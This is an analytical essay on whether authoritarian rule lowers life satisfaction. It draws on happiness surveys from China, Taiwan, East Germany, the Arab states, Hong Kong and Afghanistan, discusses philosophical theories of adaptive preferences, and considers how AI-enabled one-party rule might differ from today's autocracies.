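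Prati concludes that there is no clear and consistent effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a substantial one. Five years after a turn to autocracy, the 95% range runs from −0.51 to +0.45. Prati also held national income constant, so the estimate leaves out any harm a new dictator does to wellbeing by lowering national income.

*The Political Economy of Life Satisfaction* also relies on changes within countries. It uses up to 171,372 answers to the World Values Survey from 80 countries and finds no clear direct effect of either democracy or national wealth on satisfaction. It does find that personal income matters much less in freer countries. One standard deviation more income went with 0.35 points more satisfaction in relatively free countries and 0.61 points in relatively unfree ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap between people one standard deviation above and below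 the average income would then be about 0.7 points in the freer countries and 1.2 in the less free ones. A democracy and an autocracy with the same average satisfaction could therefore differ considerably in how satisfied their poor are.

Loriente's (2025) working paper, *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, found larger effects by adding up the years each respondent had lived under democracy. One standard deviation more lifetime exposure was associated with life satisfaction 0.159 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.4 points if answers have a standard deviation of 2.4. Exposure between the ages of 18 and 25 was associated with about 0.16 points. Loriente got similar results after predicting each country's level of democracy from earlier changes in neighboring countries, which reduces the risk that happiness is causing democracy. But the estimates for happiness match those for life satisfaction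 to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. One set of graphs also shows lifetime exposure to democracy lowering income and health, while the main tables show it raising both. Finally, Loriente found that democracy made almost no difference at the bottom of the distribution, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the poor benefit most.

### Recent research on democratic decline

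Most newer studies report that democracy raises wellbeing, but they don't settle by how much. *The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being* uses data from 144 countries for 2005–2020, nearly the same years as Prati's, and reaches the opposite conclusion, that all five kinds of democracy raise life satisfaction. It corrects for reverse causation using statistical patterns within the data instead of an outside event, so the result depends on assumptions that are hard to check. *Democratic Backsliding and Subjective Well-Being*, by Bromo and Pacek, describes early results in which democratic decline is associated with lower wellbeing.

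*The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy* (2026) uses three cross-national surveys to test whether people in democracies are happier because they feel more in control of their lives. It separates how democratic experts rate a country from how democratic its citizens believe it is. PsyPost's *How perceiving your country as democratic boosts mental health* reports that citizens' beliefs were more directly linked to their psychological needs than expert ratings were, and cautions that cause and effect may run both ways. If the belief itself improves wellbeing, a regime could get some of the benefit by persuading its citizens that they live in a democracy.

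National averages may also hide opposite reactions to the same events, because a rise in one group's wellbeing can offset a fall in another's. PsyPost's *The psychological divide between Democrats and Republicans during democratic backsliding* concerns the United States in early 2025, when supporters and opponents of the new administration felt differently.

### China and Taiwan

Taiwan scores 0.64 points higher than mainland China in the latest ranking, and its income per person, adjusted for prices, is about three times as high. Multiplying the income coefficient from a cross-country model by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, gives an estimate of how much of the gap this income difference explains. The coefficient from Helliwell and colleagues, 0.297, gives 0.33 points, about half the gap. The one from Bromo and colleagues, 0.66, gives 0.73 points, slightly more than the whole gap.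 The estimates probably differ mainly because Helliwell and colleagues hold health constant, although higher incomes can improve it.

The difference left for politics and everything else is therefore between 0.3 points in Taiwan's favor and 0.1 in China's. This assumes that the web survey in China and the telephone survey in Taiwan are comparable and that people answered honestly. If Chinese respondents overstated their satisfaction as much as in the fairly pessimistic case considered earlier, both ends of the range would shift 0.9 points toward Taiwan.

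Arepo's point that Communist Party rule may have kept China poorer applies here too. But Taiwan grew rich largely under an authoritarian government, which kept martial law until 1987, and voters first elected the president directly in 1996. Much of the income gap therefore reflects the difference between Mao's economic policies and those of another dictatorship. The full 0.64 points may be a fair measure of how much Communist Party rule has lowered the mainland's score, but it overstates the effect of not holding elections.

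### Germany and the rest of the former communist bloc

Divided Germany comes closer to an experiment, because people with the same language and a shared history lived under two systems for four decades. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year, first included East Germans in June 1990, a few months before reunification. Their life satisfaction averaged about 6.6 out of 10, compared with about 7.3 in the West. A year later the East German average had dropped to about 6, and it took much of the decade to recover.

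East Germans became less satisfied in the first year of democracy, but mass unemployment is a more likely cause than democracy itself, since factories were closing across the East. Satisfaction later recovered, and Paul Frijters and colleagues attributed 35–40% of the recovery to rising household incomes. The rest could reflect political freedom, but also better housing, cleaner air and a wider choice of goods. The panel's first data on East Germans date from June 1990, after the Wall fell. By then they had voted freely and could travel, so their answers don't show how satisfied they had been under the dictatorship.

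The East–West gap of 0.7 points in 1990 is about as large as the gap between China and Taiwan, and it too reflects a large difference in living standards as well as politics. Inna Petrunyk and Christian Pfeifer found that part of the gap remained in 2013 after they adjusted for income and unemployment, though it was smaller among younger people.

Elsewhere in Eastern Europe, people were for years less satisfied than their incomes would predict. *The Happiness Gap in Eastern Europe* (Djankov, Nikolova and Zilinsky, 2016) examined this gap a quarter of a century after communism fell. Economists have proposed causes including corrupt and ineffective governments, the loss of secure jobs, worse public services and economic instability. Sergei Guriev and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the gap was much larger among older people, whose training had lost its value in a market economy. This suggests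 that the upheaval of the 1990s lowered satisfaction. But older people had also lived longest under communism, so their lower satisfaction could be lasting damage from the old regime.

The gap has since largely closed. Czechia now scores 6.821 and neighboring Austria 6.845. Serbia, Bulgaria, Georgia, Latvia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina have gained the most since 2006–2010, and Serbia now scores about as high as the United Kingdom. Yet V-Dem has recently classed both Serbia and Georgia as electoral autocracies. Growing incomes can evidently outweigh, at least at first, whatever people lose when their elections become less fair.

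### The Arab states before 2011

Satisfaction can also fall sharply under an authoritarian government whose economic statistics look healthy. *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2018) reports that Egypt's average on the 0–10 scale fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010 while income per person grew. Satisfaction also fell significantly in Tunisia, Syria, Libya and Yemen. Across the region, extreme poverty had declined except in Yemen, child mortality had fallen, and school enrollment had risen.

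Arampatzi and colleagues compared people's complaints and their satisfaction with their circumstances in 2009–10, and estimated how much each contributed to the decline. Dissatisfaction with living standards contributed most, followed by unemployment and falling earnings. Cronyism also became more important to how people rated their lives, particularly in the countries where the uprisings were most intense.

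Few of these complaints are directly about the lack of elections, and Arampatzi and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a weak link between democracy and happiness in the region. But they suggest that people may have expressed political discontent as economic discontent. Arab governments had offered subsidized food, free schooling and public jobs in exchange for political support. When the money ran short, people who had accepted this bargain may have complained about their standard of living before they complained about the system. Well-connected families took many of the gains from economic reform, and voters could not remove the governments that allowed this.

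If so, a regression that holds unemployment and corruption constant would miss much of the regime's effect in Egypt. But rising food prices also hurt people at the time, and governments everywhere faced those. Removing the ruler did not lastingly raise Egypt's score, which is now 3.862, well below its level on the eve of the uprising, but the country's democratic opening lasted only about two years.

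### Hong Kong since 2019 and Afghanistan since 2021

Hong Kong was never a full democracy, but it had a free press, independent courts and an active opposition until Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020. The World Happiness Report gave the city 5.430 in its 2019 edition, which covered 2016–2018, and its current score is 5.569. If these scores are taken at face value, average life evaluations were slightly higher after one of the sharpest losses of political freedom in a rich society.

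A better test is to compare Hong Kong with similar places over the same period. Hong Kong gained 0.14 points, while Taiwan gained 0.27 and Singapore 0.32, so Hong Kong's gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points smaller. The pandemic affected all three, but Hong Kong's restrictions lasted longer. Many of its unhappiest residents also left. If 3% of the population emigrated and those people had scored two points lower than the rest, their departure would have raised the average by 0.06 points. Some of those who stayed may also answer surveys more cautiously now.

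Afghanistan's ladder score has changed much more, falling by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 edition of the World Happiness Report, but more than half of that fall came before the Taliban returned to power. Gallup's yearly average fell from about 4.2 in 2016 to 2.4 in 2019, as the war intensified under an elected but corrupt government. It was still 2.4 in the second half of 2021, when Gallup interviewed people during the takeover, and dropped to 1.3 in 2022.

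The fall of about 1.1 points after the Taliban takeover is the largest in these cases that could plausibly be due to a change of regime, but it also has other causes. Foreign governments cut off most of the aid that had paid for public services, and the economy shrank by about a quarter. In the cross-country models, losing a quarter of income lowers the ladder score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, though these models were not built for a country near famine. The fighting also mostly stopped, which should have raised scores. The Taliban's treatment of women probably explains some of the decline, since the gap between men and women has widened, but men's scores are extremely low too.

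The comparison is also between two authoritarian regimes in the same country, because V-Dem classed the previous government as an electoral autocracy. The difference between the two regimes was larger than most estimates of the difference between authoritarian and democratic rule.

### Does the regime stop mattering in rich and safe countries?

The Gulf monarchies and Singapore are the best evidence that a country can score high without free elections. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Kuwait all score between 6.5 and 6.9, in the same range as the United States, Britain, France and Spain. Residents of the first four have high average incomes and face little violent crime, and the lack of free elections does not obviously lower their average scores.

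The ten highest-scoring countries are all democracies, however, and Finland scores 0.94 points higher than the Emirates. The Nordic countries also have unusually honest governments and high levels of trust, so elections alone can't explain their lead. Money can't explain it either, which fits Helliwell and Huang's result. When Bromo and colleagues divided their sample by income, the effects were clearest in middle-income countries, but each group was small.

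A rich autocracy can therefore satisfy its average resident about as well as many rich democracies do. The regime still matters in a rich country, because people under an unchecked ruler stay rich and safe only as long as the ruler's decisions allow it.

### Disasters that an average leaves out

This suggests that the main harm of authoritarian rule may be a small chance of catastrophe, such as the famines and purges of the last century, which surveys taken in quiet years would miss. The survey record is too short to rule this out. A regime with a 1% chance of disaster each year has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one (0.99^20). Gallup has polled China only since the mid-2000s, long after the Mao era. Pollsters also tend to lose access when conditions are worst, as in Afghanistan in 2024 and 2025.

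A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that once a century a ruler causes a disaster that lowers the average ladder score by 3 points for three years and kills 5% of the population, each of whom would have lived another 40 years at 4 points above neutral. The survivors' lower scores amount to a loss of about 9 points per person over the century, or 0.09 points a year. The lost years of life add another 8, or 0.08 a year. The total is about 0.17 points a year, none of which would appear in a survey taken in an ordinary year.

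That is about as large as the ordinary effects in some of the studies above, and enough to double a small one. It is not enough to make the average life in China worse than no life at all. Disasters would dominate the total only if they were much more frequent, killed far more people or lasted indefinitely. Averaging also treats the deaths of millions as a small loss spread over everyone, which many people would reject even if the arithmetic were correct.

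### The size of the effect in ladder points

The evidence best supports an advantage of about 0.2 to 0.5 points for a consolidated democracy over a closed autocracy with the same income, health and quality of government. The lower end is close to Loriente's estimate for exposure in early adulthood. It is also close to the gap between China and Taiwan that remains after accounting for income, using the smaller estimate of how much income explains. The upper end comes from the polyarchy index. Prati's results are compatible with the whole range, and also with no effect.

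The total effect is larger if democracy also improves the conditions that these studies hold constant. An improvement of one standard deviation in government quality would add about 0.25 points. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that democratization raises income per person by about 20% in the long run, which would add another 0.05 to 0.12 points. Adding both to the direct effect gives a total of about 0.5 to 0.9 points. Democracy probably isn't responsible for all of the improvement in government, since Singapore lacks free elections but has one of the world's most competent administrations, and many democracies have poor ones.

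If the regime effect is 0.4 points, a democratic China would score about 6.5 instead of 6.074. China's present surplus above the neutral point would then be 91% of its surplus under democracy if the neutral point is 2, and 73% if it is 5. With a regime effect of 0.9 points, the figures fall to 82% and 54%. These percentages describe ordinary years under a government like China's. Under a regime like the Taliban's, the average score could fall below even a low neutral point.

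## Whether contentment shaped by propaganda and low expectations counts

Even if people in China answer surveys sincerely and most score above the neutral point, a critic can object that they are content only because the regime has limited what they know or hope for. The fifth step of the argument is that such contentment still counts as wellbeing. Whether it does depends partly on what wellbeing is, which no survey can settle, and partly on how much regimes influence contentment, which researchers have begun to measure.

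### Wants that shrink to fit

The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the objection with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping them from him. Elster called wants like the fox's adaptive preferences. Someone who learned early that complaining about officials changes nothing may stop caring about having a say in government, and may then truthfully tell a pollster that her life lacks nothing important.

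Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist may. The fox, by contrast, changes his mind without noticing, to escape frustration. Elster also separated adaptation from manipulation, in which people shape someone else's wants for their own purposes. A censor who hides how people live abroad manipulates his readers, but a villager who never expected to choose her rulers may have adapted without any censorship. Telling people the truth might undo the censor's work without changing the villager's expectations.

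The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows were probably no healthier, but they had learned not to see their condition as something to complain about. Sen also noted that people in Kerala, where Indians live longest, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter. Schooling and access to doctors seem to make people more aware of their illnesses. If life evaluations work the same way, they could understate how well people live in a freer and better-educated country.

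The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a desert region of southern India who had no reliable clean water. They felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it as unjust. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to what governments owe people, and proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do, including taking part in politics.

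Low expectations could raise a ladder score in two ways. A woman who expects little may feel better because she is disappointed less often. Or she may feel no better but still choose a higher step, because the top of the ladder is the best life she can imagine for herself and she cannot imagine one much better than her own. This second effect is a problem of scale use, of the kind researchers try to correct with vignettes. The philosophical dispute is about cases in which she really is more content.

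### What each theory counts

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) discusses life satisfaction theories of wellbeing, which have attracted less attention than hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. On the simplest of these, a person's wellbeing consists in her favorable judgment of her own life, so a sincere rating of 7 counts the same whether or not propaganda or low expectations shaped it.

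For a hedonist, the source of a good feeling makes no difference either. If state television persuades a farmer that the whole world admires his country, and this cheers him up for the evening, the evening was good for him. The hedonist can still condemn the broadcast for the harm it does later or to other people. On this view, propaganda that improves the farmer's opinion of his life without improving his mood adds nothing to his wellbeing, even if he then rates his life higher on the ladder.

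Critics of hedonism often cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged in a lifetime of pleasant but false experiences. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine instead that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Roughly half preferred to stay, so some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life one has. People who grew up under censorship are more like De Brigard's students than Nozick's readers, because the life shaped by false beliefs is the one they already have.

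Desire theorists disagree. On the simplest version of the theory, people are better off when they get what they actually want, so the fox who no longer wants the grapes is no worse off without them. But a regime cannot satisfy people's desires just by convincing them that they have what they want. A man who wants an honest mayor and has a corrupt one has an unsatisfied desire, even if the newspapers tell him the mayor is honest. On this theory, propaganda would benefit him only if it made him stop wanting an honest mayor.

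Other desire theorists count only the wants a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. This test deals well with censorship but less well with low expectations. A woman could know all the relevant facts about elections and still not want to vote, because she gave up caring about politics long ago.

On an objective-list theory, contentment cannot fully make up for a lack of freedom and knowledge, but the theory leaves open how much worse that lack makes a life, and surveys cannot settle the question. One theorist might judge an otherwise pleasant life only slightly worse for it, while another might regard a life of obedient ignorance as barely worth having.

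In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner (1996) argues that wellbeing is authentic happiness, meaning that a person is satisfied with her life and that her satisfaction is both informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning the facts she lacks would not change how she feels about her life, given what she cares about. It is autonomous if the values behind it are her own and not the product of indoctrination or similar conditioning. Sumner would accept what people say about their lives unless there is reason to suspect that one of these conditions fails, as there often is under a government that censors the news and teaches its ideology in schools.

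Bognar (2010) objects in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's definitions of these conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. The information condition shows why this could be a problem. If a person's own priorities determine which facts are relevant, someone the regime has taught not to care about political prisoners can be fully informed without knowing that there are any. Whether that person's contentment counts then depends on the autonomy condition, which is harder to apply because even a Swedish child absorbs her values from parents, teachers and television. Sumner needs a way to tell ordinary upbringing from indoctrination, but most schooling, in China and elsewhere, contains some of both.

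### Two nurses who both answer 7

Lin and Mei are nurses at the same hospital. They earn the same, feel equally cheerful on most days, and both rate their lives 7 out of 10. Neither knows that the city jailed several of the hospital's doctors for warning about an outbreak, because censors hid the news. If Lin found out, she would be sorry for the doctors but would still answer 7. Mei would answer 5 if she found out, because she takes pride in working at an honest hospital.

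Assume that 7 would be the right score for a woman who felt as they do and lacked neither freedom nor important information. The theories then give these results:

| Theory | Lin | Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 |
| Life satisfaction, taken at face value | 7 | 7 |
| Actual desires | 7 | Below 7 |
| Informed desires | 7 | About 5 |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | 7, if her values are her own | About 5 |
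| Objective list | Below 7 | Below 7 |

Mei loses out even if only her actual desires count, because she wants an honest hospital and doesn't have one. An objective-list theorist would count the same loss for both women, since they lack the same freedom and knowledge, even though Lin doesn't mind. A hedonist would say that telling Mei the truth would make her worse off. There could still be a good reason to tell her, since patients may die if nobody talks about outbreaks.

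Mei might answer 5 in the week she heard the news and be back to 6 a year later, as often happens after a shock. The later answer is probably the better estimate of what she would have said before, had she known.

The results change if Mei knows about the doctors but would have answered 5 had she grown up expecting to vote and speak freely. She is not missing any facts, so a theorist of informed desires has no reason to lower her score. Her satisfaction also meets Sumner's information condition, but he would have to decide whether her modest expectations are her own. Researchers could tell the first Mei what happened and see how she reacts, but they cannot give the second Mei a different childhood, which might also have led to different friends, ambitions and disappointments.

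### Authoritarian values and satisfaction in China

In *Political Values and Life Satisfaction in China*, Liu, Zhang and Vedlitz (2020) used a 2016 national survey to test whether political values predict life satisfaction. Citizens with a stronger authoritarian ideology and a stronger attachment to the nation tended to report higher life satisfaction. A critic would expect this if the regime teaches people values that make them content with the life it offers.

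Other explanations fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues found that greater life satisfaction makes Chinese people trust officials more, which suggests that contentment may also make people more favorable to the system. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes could score high on everything. Living under a government one approves of is also pleasant in democracies, where Rafael Di Tella and Robert MacCulloch found that people report being happier when the party they support is in power. A Chinese nationalist's satisfaction may be no more suspect than a British Conservative's under a Conservative government, unless the state instilled his nationalism.

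There is some evidence that the state can shape people's views. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied the gradual introduction of new politics textbooks in Chinese schools in the 2000s, and found that students who used them had views closer to those the government wanted to promote. But they did not show that the textbooks made anyone more satisfied. Researchers have found that schooling affects values and that values correlate with satisfaction, but they have not followed the same students to see whether what they were taught changed how satisfied they were later.

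### West German television in the East

If contentment depends on keeping people ignorant of better lives elsewhere, foreign media should reduce it. Kern and Hainmueller's *Opium for the Masses* (2009) tested a similar prediction in East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but hills and distance cut off much of the Dresden district. It used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. The state's youth research institute had collected the answers anonymously in a sealed urn and kept the results secret.

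Kern and Hainmueller compared regions with different access to West German television. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. In Dresden 30% of respondents watched at least occasionally, against 97% in the other districts. If average support for the regime was 0.15 points higher outside Dresden, and television was the only reason, watching must have raised support by about 0.22 points (0.15 divided by 0.67, the difference in the share who watched). Their estimates of this increase, most of which also adjust for age, family background and other characteristics, range from about 0.15 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

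Kern and Hainmueller think the main explanation is that satisfaction with leisure rose, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. East Germans had few restaurants, clubs or cinemas, and mostly used Western channels for entertainment. Reports of crime and unemployment in the West may also have put some viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for this is weaker.

People's behavior shows the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television had 6.0 applications to emigrate per 1,000 people, against 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. Applicants risked losing their jobs, so few would have applied lightly. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, officials told their superiors that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn their applications. In August 1988 the Politburo legalised most private dishes.

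These results count against the simple view that contentment under authoritarian rule collapses once people can see how others live, but the broadcasts combined news with entertainment, and the news alone might have lowered support. Kern and Hainmueller describe viewers as more satisfied with life in East Germany, but their reported results cover only support for the regime and satisfaction with leisure. Despite the added support, mass protests brought down the regime within a year.

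On Sumner's theory, East Germans with Western television had a better claim to authentic satisfaction than people in Dresden, who lacked it, because they knew more about the alternative. A critic can reply that entertainment distracted them from demanding something better, and the Politburo seems to have valued it for that reason. But this objection is separate from the one about ignorance. A hedonist would say that television improved their wellbeing by making their evenings more enjoyable.

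### Uncensored internet for Beijing students

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang describe an experiment that separates information from entertainment more clearly. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave a random group 18 months of free access to software that bypasses internet censorship. According to a 2018 draft of the paper, nearly half of those who received only the software never activated it, and almost none of the rest read blocked news sites. For four months, the researchers also sent some students newsletters about foreign news outlets, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers they could find on the Chinese-language site of the New York Times. These students kept reading the site long after the payments stopped.

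By the final survey, about a year after the last quiz, they had become much more critical of the government than students without the software or the encouragement. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated its economic performance 1.25 points lower and its domestic political performance 1.31 points lower, and trusted the central government 1.58 points less. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad than the others, 21% of whom had such plans.

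Chen and Yang don't report life satisfaction or happiness. A student who came to think less of the government still had the same friends, health and exam results, so her ladder score might not have changed. It might also have fallen, since she now expected slower growth and was more likely to want to leave. A question about life satisfaction in the final survey could have shown how much of these students' contentment depended on censorship, though the result would have applied only to students at elite universities.

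The experiment also shows how difficult it is to say what an informed person would think. The students who read foreign news expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, while the others expected about 6.8%. The official figure was 6.9%. Many foreign economists distrust China's official statistics, but measured against that figure, reading foreign news made the students' forecasts less accurate. Those students also overestimated American growth by more than the others did. Uncensored news doesn't necessarily make people well informed, so if they gave a lower ladder score after reading it, that score would not necessarily be more authentic.

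The students' initial indifference is an example of an adaptive preference. Most did not want foreign news even when it was free, apparently because they thought it would tell them little new. After reading it for a while, 23% paid to keep the software. Someone who counts only actual desires would say that censorship had done these students little harm before the experiment, because they weren't missing anything they wanted, while someone who counts informed desires would say it had been harming them all along.

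### Replies to the objection

People in democracies also adapt their expectations to their circumstances. American workers may accept two weeks of holiday a year because they have never had more, and advertising shapes what people everywhere think they need. If adaptation disqualifies contentment, much of the satisfaction in Taiwan and the United States must be excluded too, and the comparison between systems may not change much. Critics of authoritarian rule can answer that democracies let people publish facts and arguments that might make them discontented, whereas censorship removes the means of discovering that their contentment is mistaken. This difference justifies discounting contentment more heavily in closed autocracies, but some discount should still apply in democracies.

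It can also be patronising to overrule what people say about their own lives. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a religious community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. Many dislike parts of this life and know well what they give up, but they also value the standing it gives them and have reasons for accepting the trade-off. An outsider who attributes their choices to conditioning would miss most of this. Similarly, a Chinese engineer who has read foreign newspapers for years may prefer stability to elections after thinking about both. If a critic treats the engineer's satisfaction as proof of indoctrination, and would have treated dissatisfaction as proof of oppression, no answer the engineer gave could count in the regime's favor.

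The charge of paternalism does not apply to every critic, because one can condemn censorship without telling anyone that her life is worse than she thinks. Lin may be right that her life is going well, even though the city was wrong to jail the doctors. But a critic who argues this way is no longer objecting to the fifth step, because the complaint is about justice and does not dispute people's reported satisfaction.

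Adaptation to hardship is also often incomplete. Andrew Clark and colleagues followed people in Germany for about two decades and found that those who became poor were less satisfied and showed little sign of getting used to poverty. The low ratings in Afghanistan under the Taliban, in Egypt just before 2011 and in Russia after seventy years of official optimism suggest that people there had not fully adapted either. If low expectations could make any conditions tolerable, these ratings should have been much higher.

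This evidence is strongest for hardships that people feel directly, such as hunger, pain and unemployment. The lack of a free press or a real vote is easier to overlook, and people may adapt to it almost completely. Incomplete adaptation is therefore some assurance that people in China who say they are content are not secretly miserable, but not that they would be as content if they knew what they were missing. A regime that used AI to shape beliefs and desires might be able to weaken even the assurance that they are not miserable.

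### How large a discount would matter

If some people are like Mei and would score 2 points lower with full information, correcting for this lowers the national average by 2 points times their share of the population. No study has measured that share, but suppose it is 30% in China and zero in Taiwan, which is generous to the critic. China's latest score would fall from 6.07 to 5.47. With a neutral point of 2, its surplus would fall from 86% of Taiwan's to 74%. With a neutral point of 5, it would fall from 63% to 28%.

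Discounting contentment shaped by propaganda and low expectations weakens the claim that an authoritarian future would be nearly as good as a democratic one much more than the claim that most people's lives would be worth living. If the neutral point is 2, learning the truth would have to make everyone in China about 4 points less satisfied to bring the country's average down to neutral. A much smaller drop would be enough with a neutral point of 5, such as 2 points in just over half the population.

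For an objective-list theorist, the deduction applies to everyone who lacks the freedom or knowledge, including people like Lin. A deduction of 1 point per person would lower China's average to 5.07, barely above a neutral point of 5. If the neutral point is 2, it would take a deduction of more than 4 points to put the average life below neutral. Someone who defends a deduction that large has to accept that political freedom and uncensored news can outweigh most of what people in China value in their own lives, including their families, friends and work.

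## Whether today's autocracies predict an authoritarian future run with AI

Every government in the surveys needs farmers, engineers and taxpayers, its soldiers can refuse orders, and its leaders eventually die. Advanced AI could weaken or remove each of these constraints, which casts doubt on the sixth step of the argument, that a regime with such AI would treat people much as today's authoritarian regimes do. Some of the constraints protect people from their rulers, while others make rulers afraid and therefore harsh, so losing them could make life better or worse.

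### OscarD's case for fairly high welfare

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD supposes that the Chinese Communist Party gains lasting control through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OscarD judges that future mainly by how well lives would go, and admits that it looks considerably worse to someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

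The first reason for optimism is that if everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the ruling party, its leaders would have less to fear from protests and critical essays, and so less need to police speech in advance. Miniature drones might disable anyone who attempted serious violence, so the state could leave most other behaviour alone. Advanced AI might also make central planning work, though it has historically produced less innovation than markets. A planner that could process information as well as a market would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrial drive of 1958–62, which led to famine.

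OscarD also argues that most people in such a future, biological or digital, would be culturally Han Chinese. The state might have assimilated minorities, perhaps brutally, or given them little part in settling space. The victims of persecution in Xinjiang and Tibet, however terrible their treatment, would be a tiny share of a population of trillions.

Even so, OscarD expects such a future to miss most of its potential value. Over recent centuries people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and OscarD thinks most of these changes began in the West. If the best futures depend on more moral advances like these, a few party leaders are unlikely to discover them, and a society without open argument is unlikely to correct the leaders. OscarD blames the political system rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture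 and is far more pluralistic.

The post gives several reasons to doubt its own optimism. The main one is that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control, even when firmly entrenched. Free speech that cannot change anything may also add little to people's lives, and a planned economy might still be less efficient than a market. OscarD calls the conclusion about average welfare tentative.

Another weakness of the argument about minorities is that a regime with no ethnic minorities left can still create a class of enemies, and that class could be large. Most victims of Mao's campaigns were Han Chinese, whom the party persecuted as landlords, "rightists" or the children of either.

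### Do secure rulers repress less?

China offers a partial test, because its police acquired better surveillance at different times in different counties. The Golden Shield Project, which the central government began funding in 2001, first gave police population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later street cameras. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared counties that had completed the system with counties that had not. Local governments with the system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also provided less welfare, invested less in agriculture and supplied fewer other public goods.

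Xu's explanation is that dictators usually can't tell committed opponents from people with mild grievances, because both hide their opinions. So dictators provide clinics and roads for everyone, which satisfies the people with mild grievances and isolates the committed opponents. Surveillance lets them identify those opponents and arrest them, which costs less than providing services to everyone.

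A hypothetical example shows how better surveillance can lead a ruler to choose arrests over public services. Suppose an uprising would cost the ruler 100, public services that prevent it cost 30, and arresting its organisers costs 10 but prevents it only if the police identify them, which happens with probability *q*. The expected cost of relying on arrests is 10 + (1 − *q*) × 100. If *q* is 0.5, this comes to 60, so the ruler pays for public services. If surveillance raises *q* to 0.9, it falls to 20, so the ruler relies on arrests instead.

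Xu's findings support OscarD's doubt more than OscarD's hope, though they don't strictly rule out the hope. Police in these counties had become better at preventing unrest, but the party could still imagine losing power, which it could not do in the future OscarD describes. In the example, that would reduce the cost of an uprising from 100 to almost nothing, and the cheapest policy would then be to spend nothing on either arrests or clinics. A ruler that secure might leave critics alone, but would also have one less reason to look after them.

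Rulers can also feel threatened when they are secure. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, yet he ordered his bloodiest purge in 1937. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, reports that mass surveillance and the suppression of civil rights in China both increased after Xi came to power in late 2012, compared with the years under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. By then the Communist Party had governed for more than six decades, and the state it controlled had grown far richer. An optimist could answer that neither leader had the complete security that AI might provide, but no ruler ever has, so there are no cases to check.

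### Workers and taxpayers

Governments build schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI able to do almost all work would end this incentive. It compares income from AI with income from oil, which many governments can collect without investing in their people. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil and Norway about 30%. Drago and Laine expect corporate taxes to replace taxes on wages. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A sharp rise in that share would be an early sign that they were right.

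They think this curse could be worse than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ports and ministries, and it has some reason to educate them because the oil will run out. A state with AI and capable robots might be able to run without people's work indefinitely.

A reader of the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two of its main examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions alone protect a country. The same reader found it implausible that AI would become good enough to do every job without becoming dangerous in its own right. AI also differs from oil in that a company with the best model can lose its lead to a rival within months, while oil keeps much of its value whatever its owner does. This difference matters less to a one-party state, which can tax whichever company is ahead.

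A ruler's lack of incentive to be generous also matters less if generosity becomes cheap. If AI made the economy 50 times larger, giving everyone today's average income would take 2% of output. A ruler with no need for his people might still spend that much out of habit, pride or kindness. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* disagree about whether China's leaders would. One expects them to share the wealth more equally than an American government would. Another thinks Xi sincerely cares about poverty and inequality, but notes that he believes hardship builds character and opposes "welfarism", his term for benefits that he thinks make people lazy.

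Existing wellbeing statistics give little idea of how much harm neglect could do. In the World Happiness Report's cross-country model, cutting income per person by three-quarters and healthy life expectancy by five years would lower the predicted ladder score by only about 0.6 points. But the model is based on countries where people can still work, farm or trade, and it includes no data on a population that owns nothing and whose labour nobody wants.

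### Oil money in the Gulf

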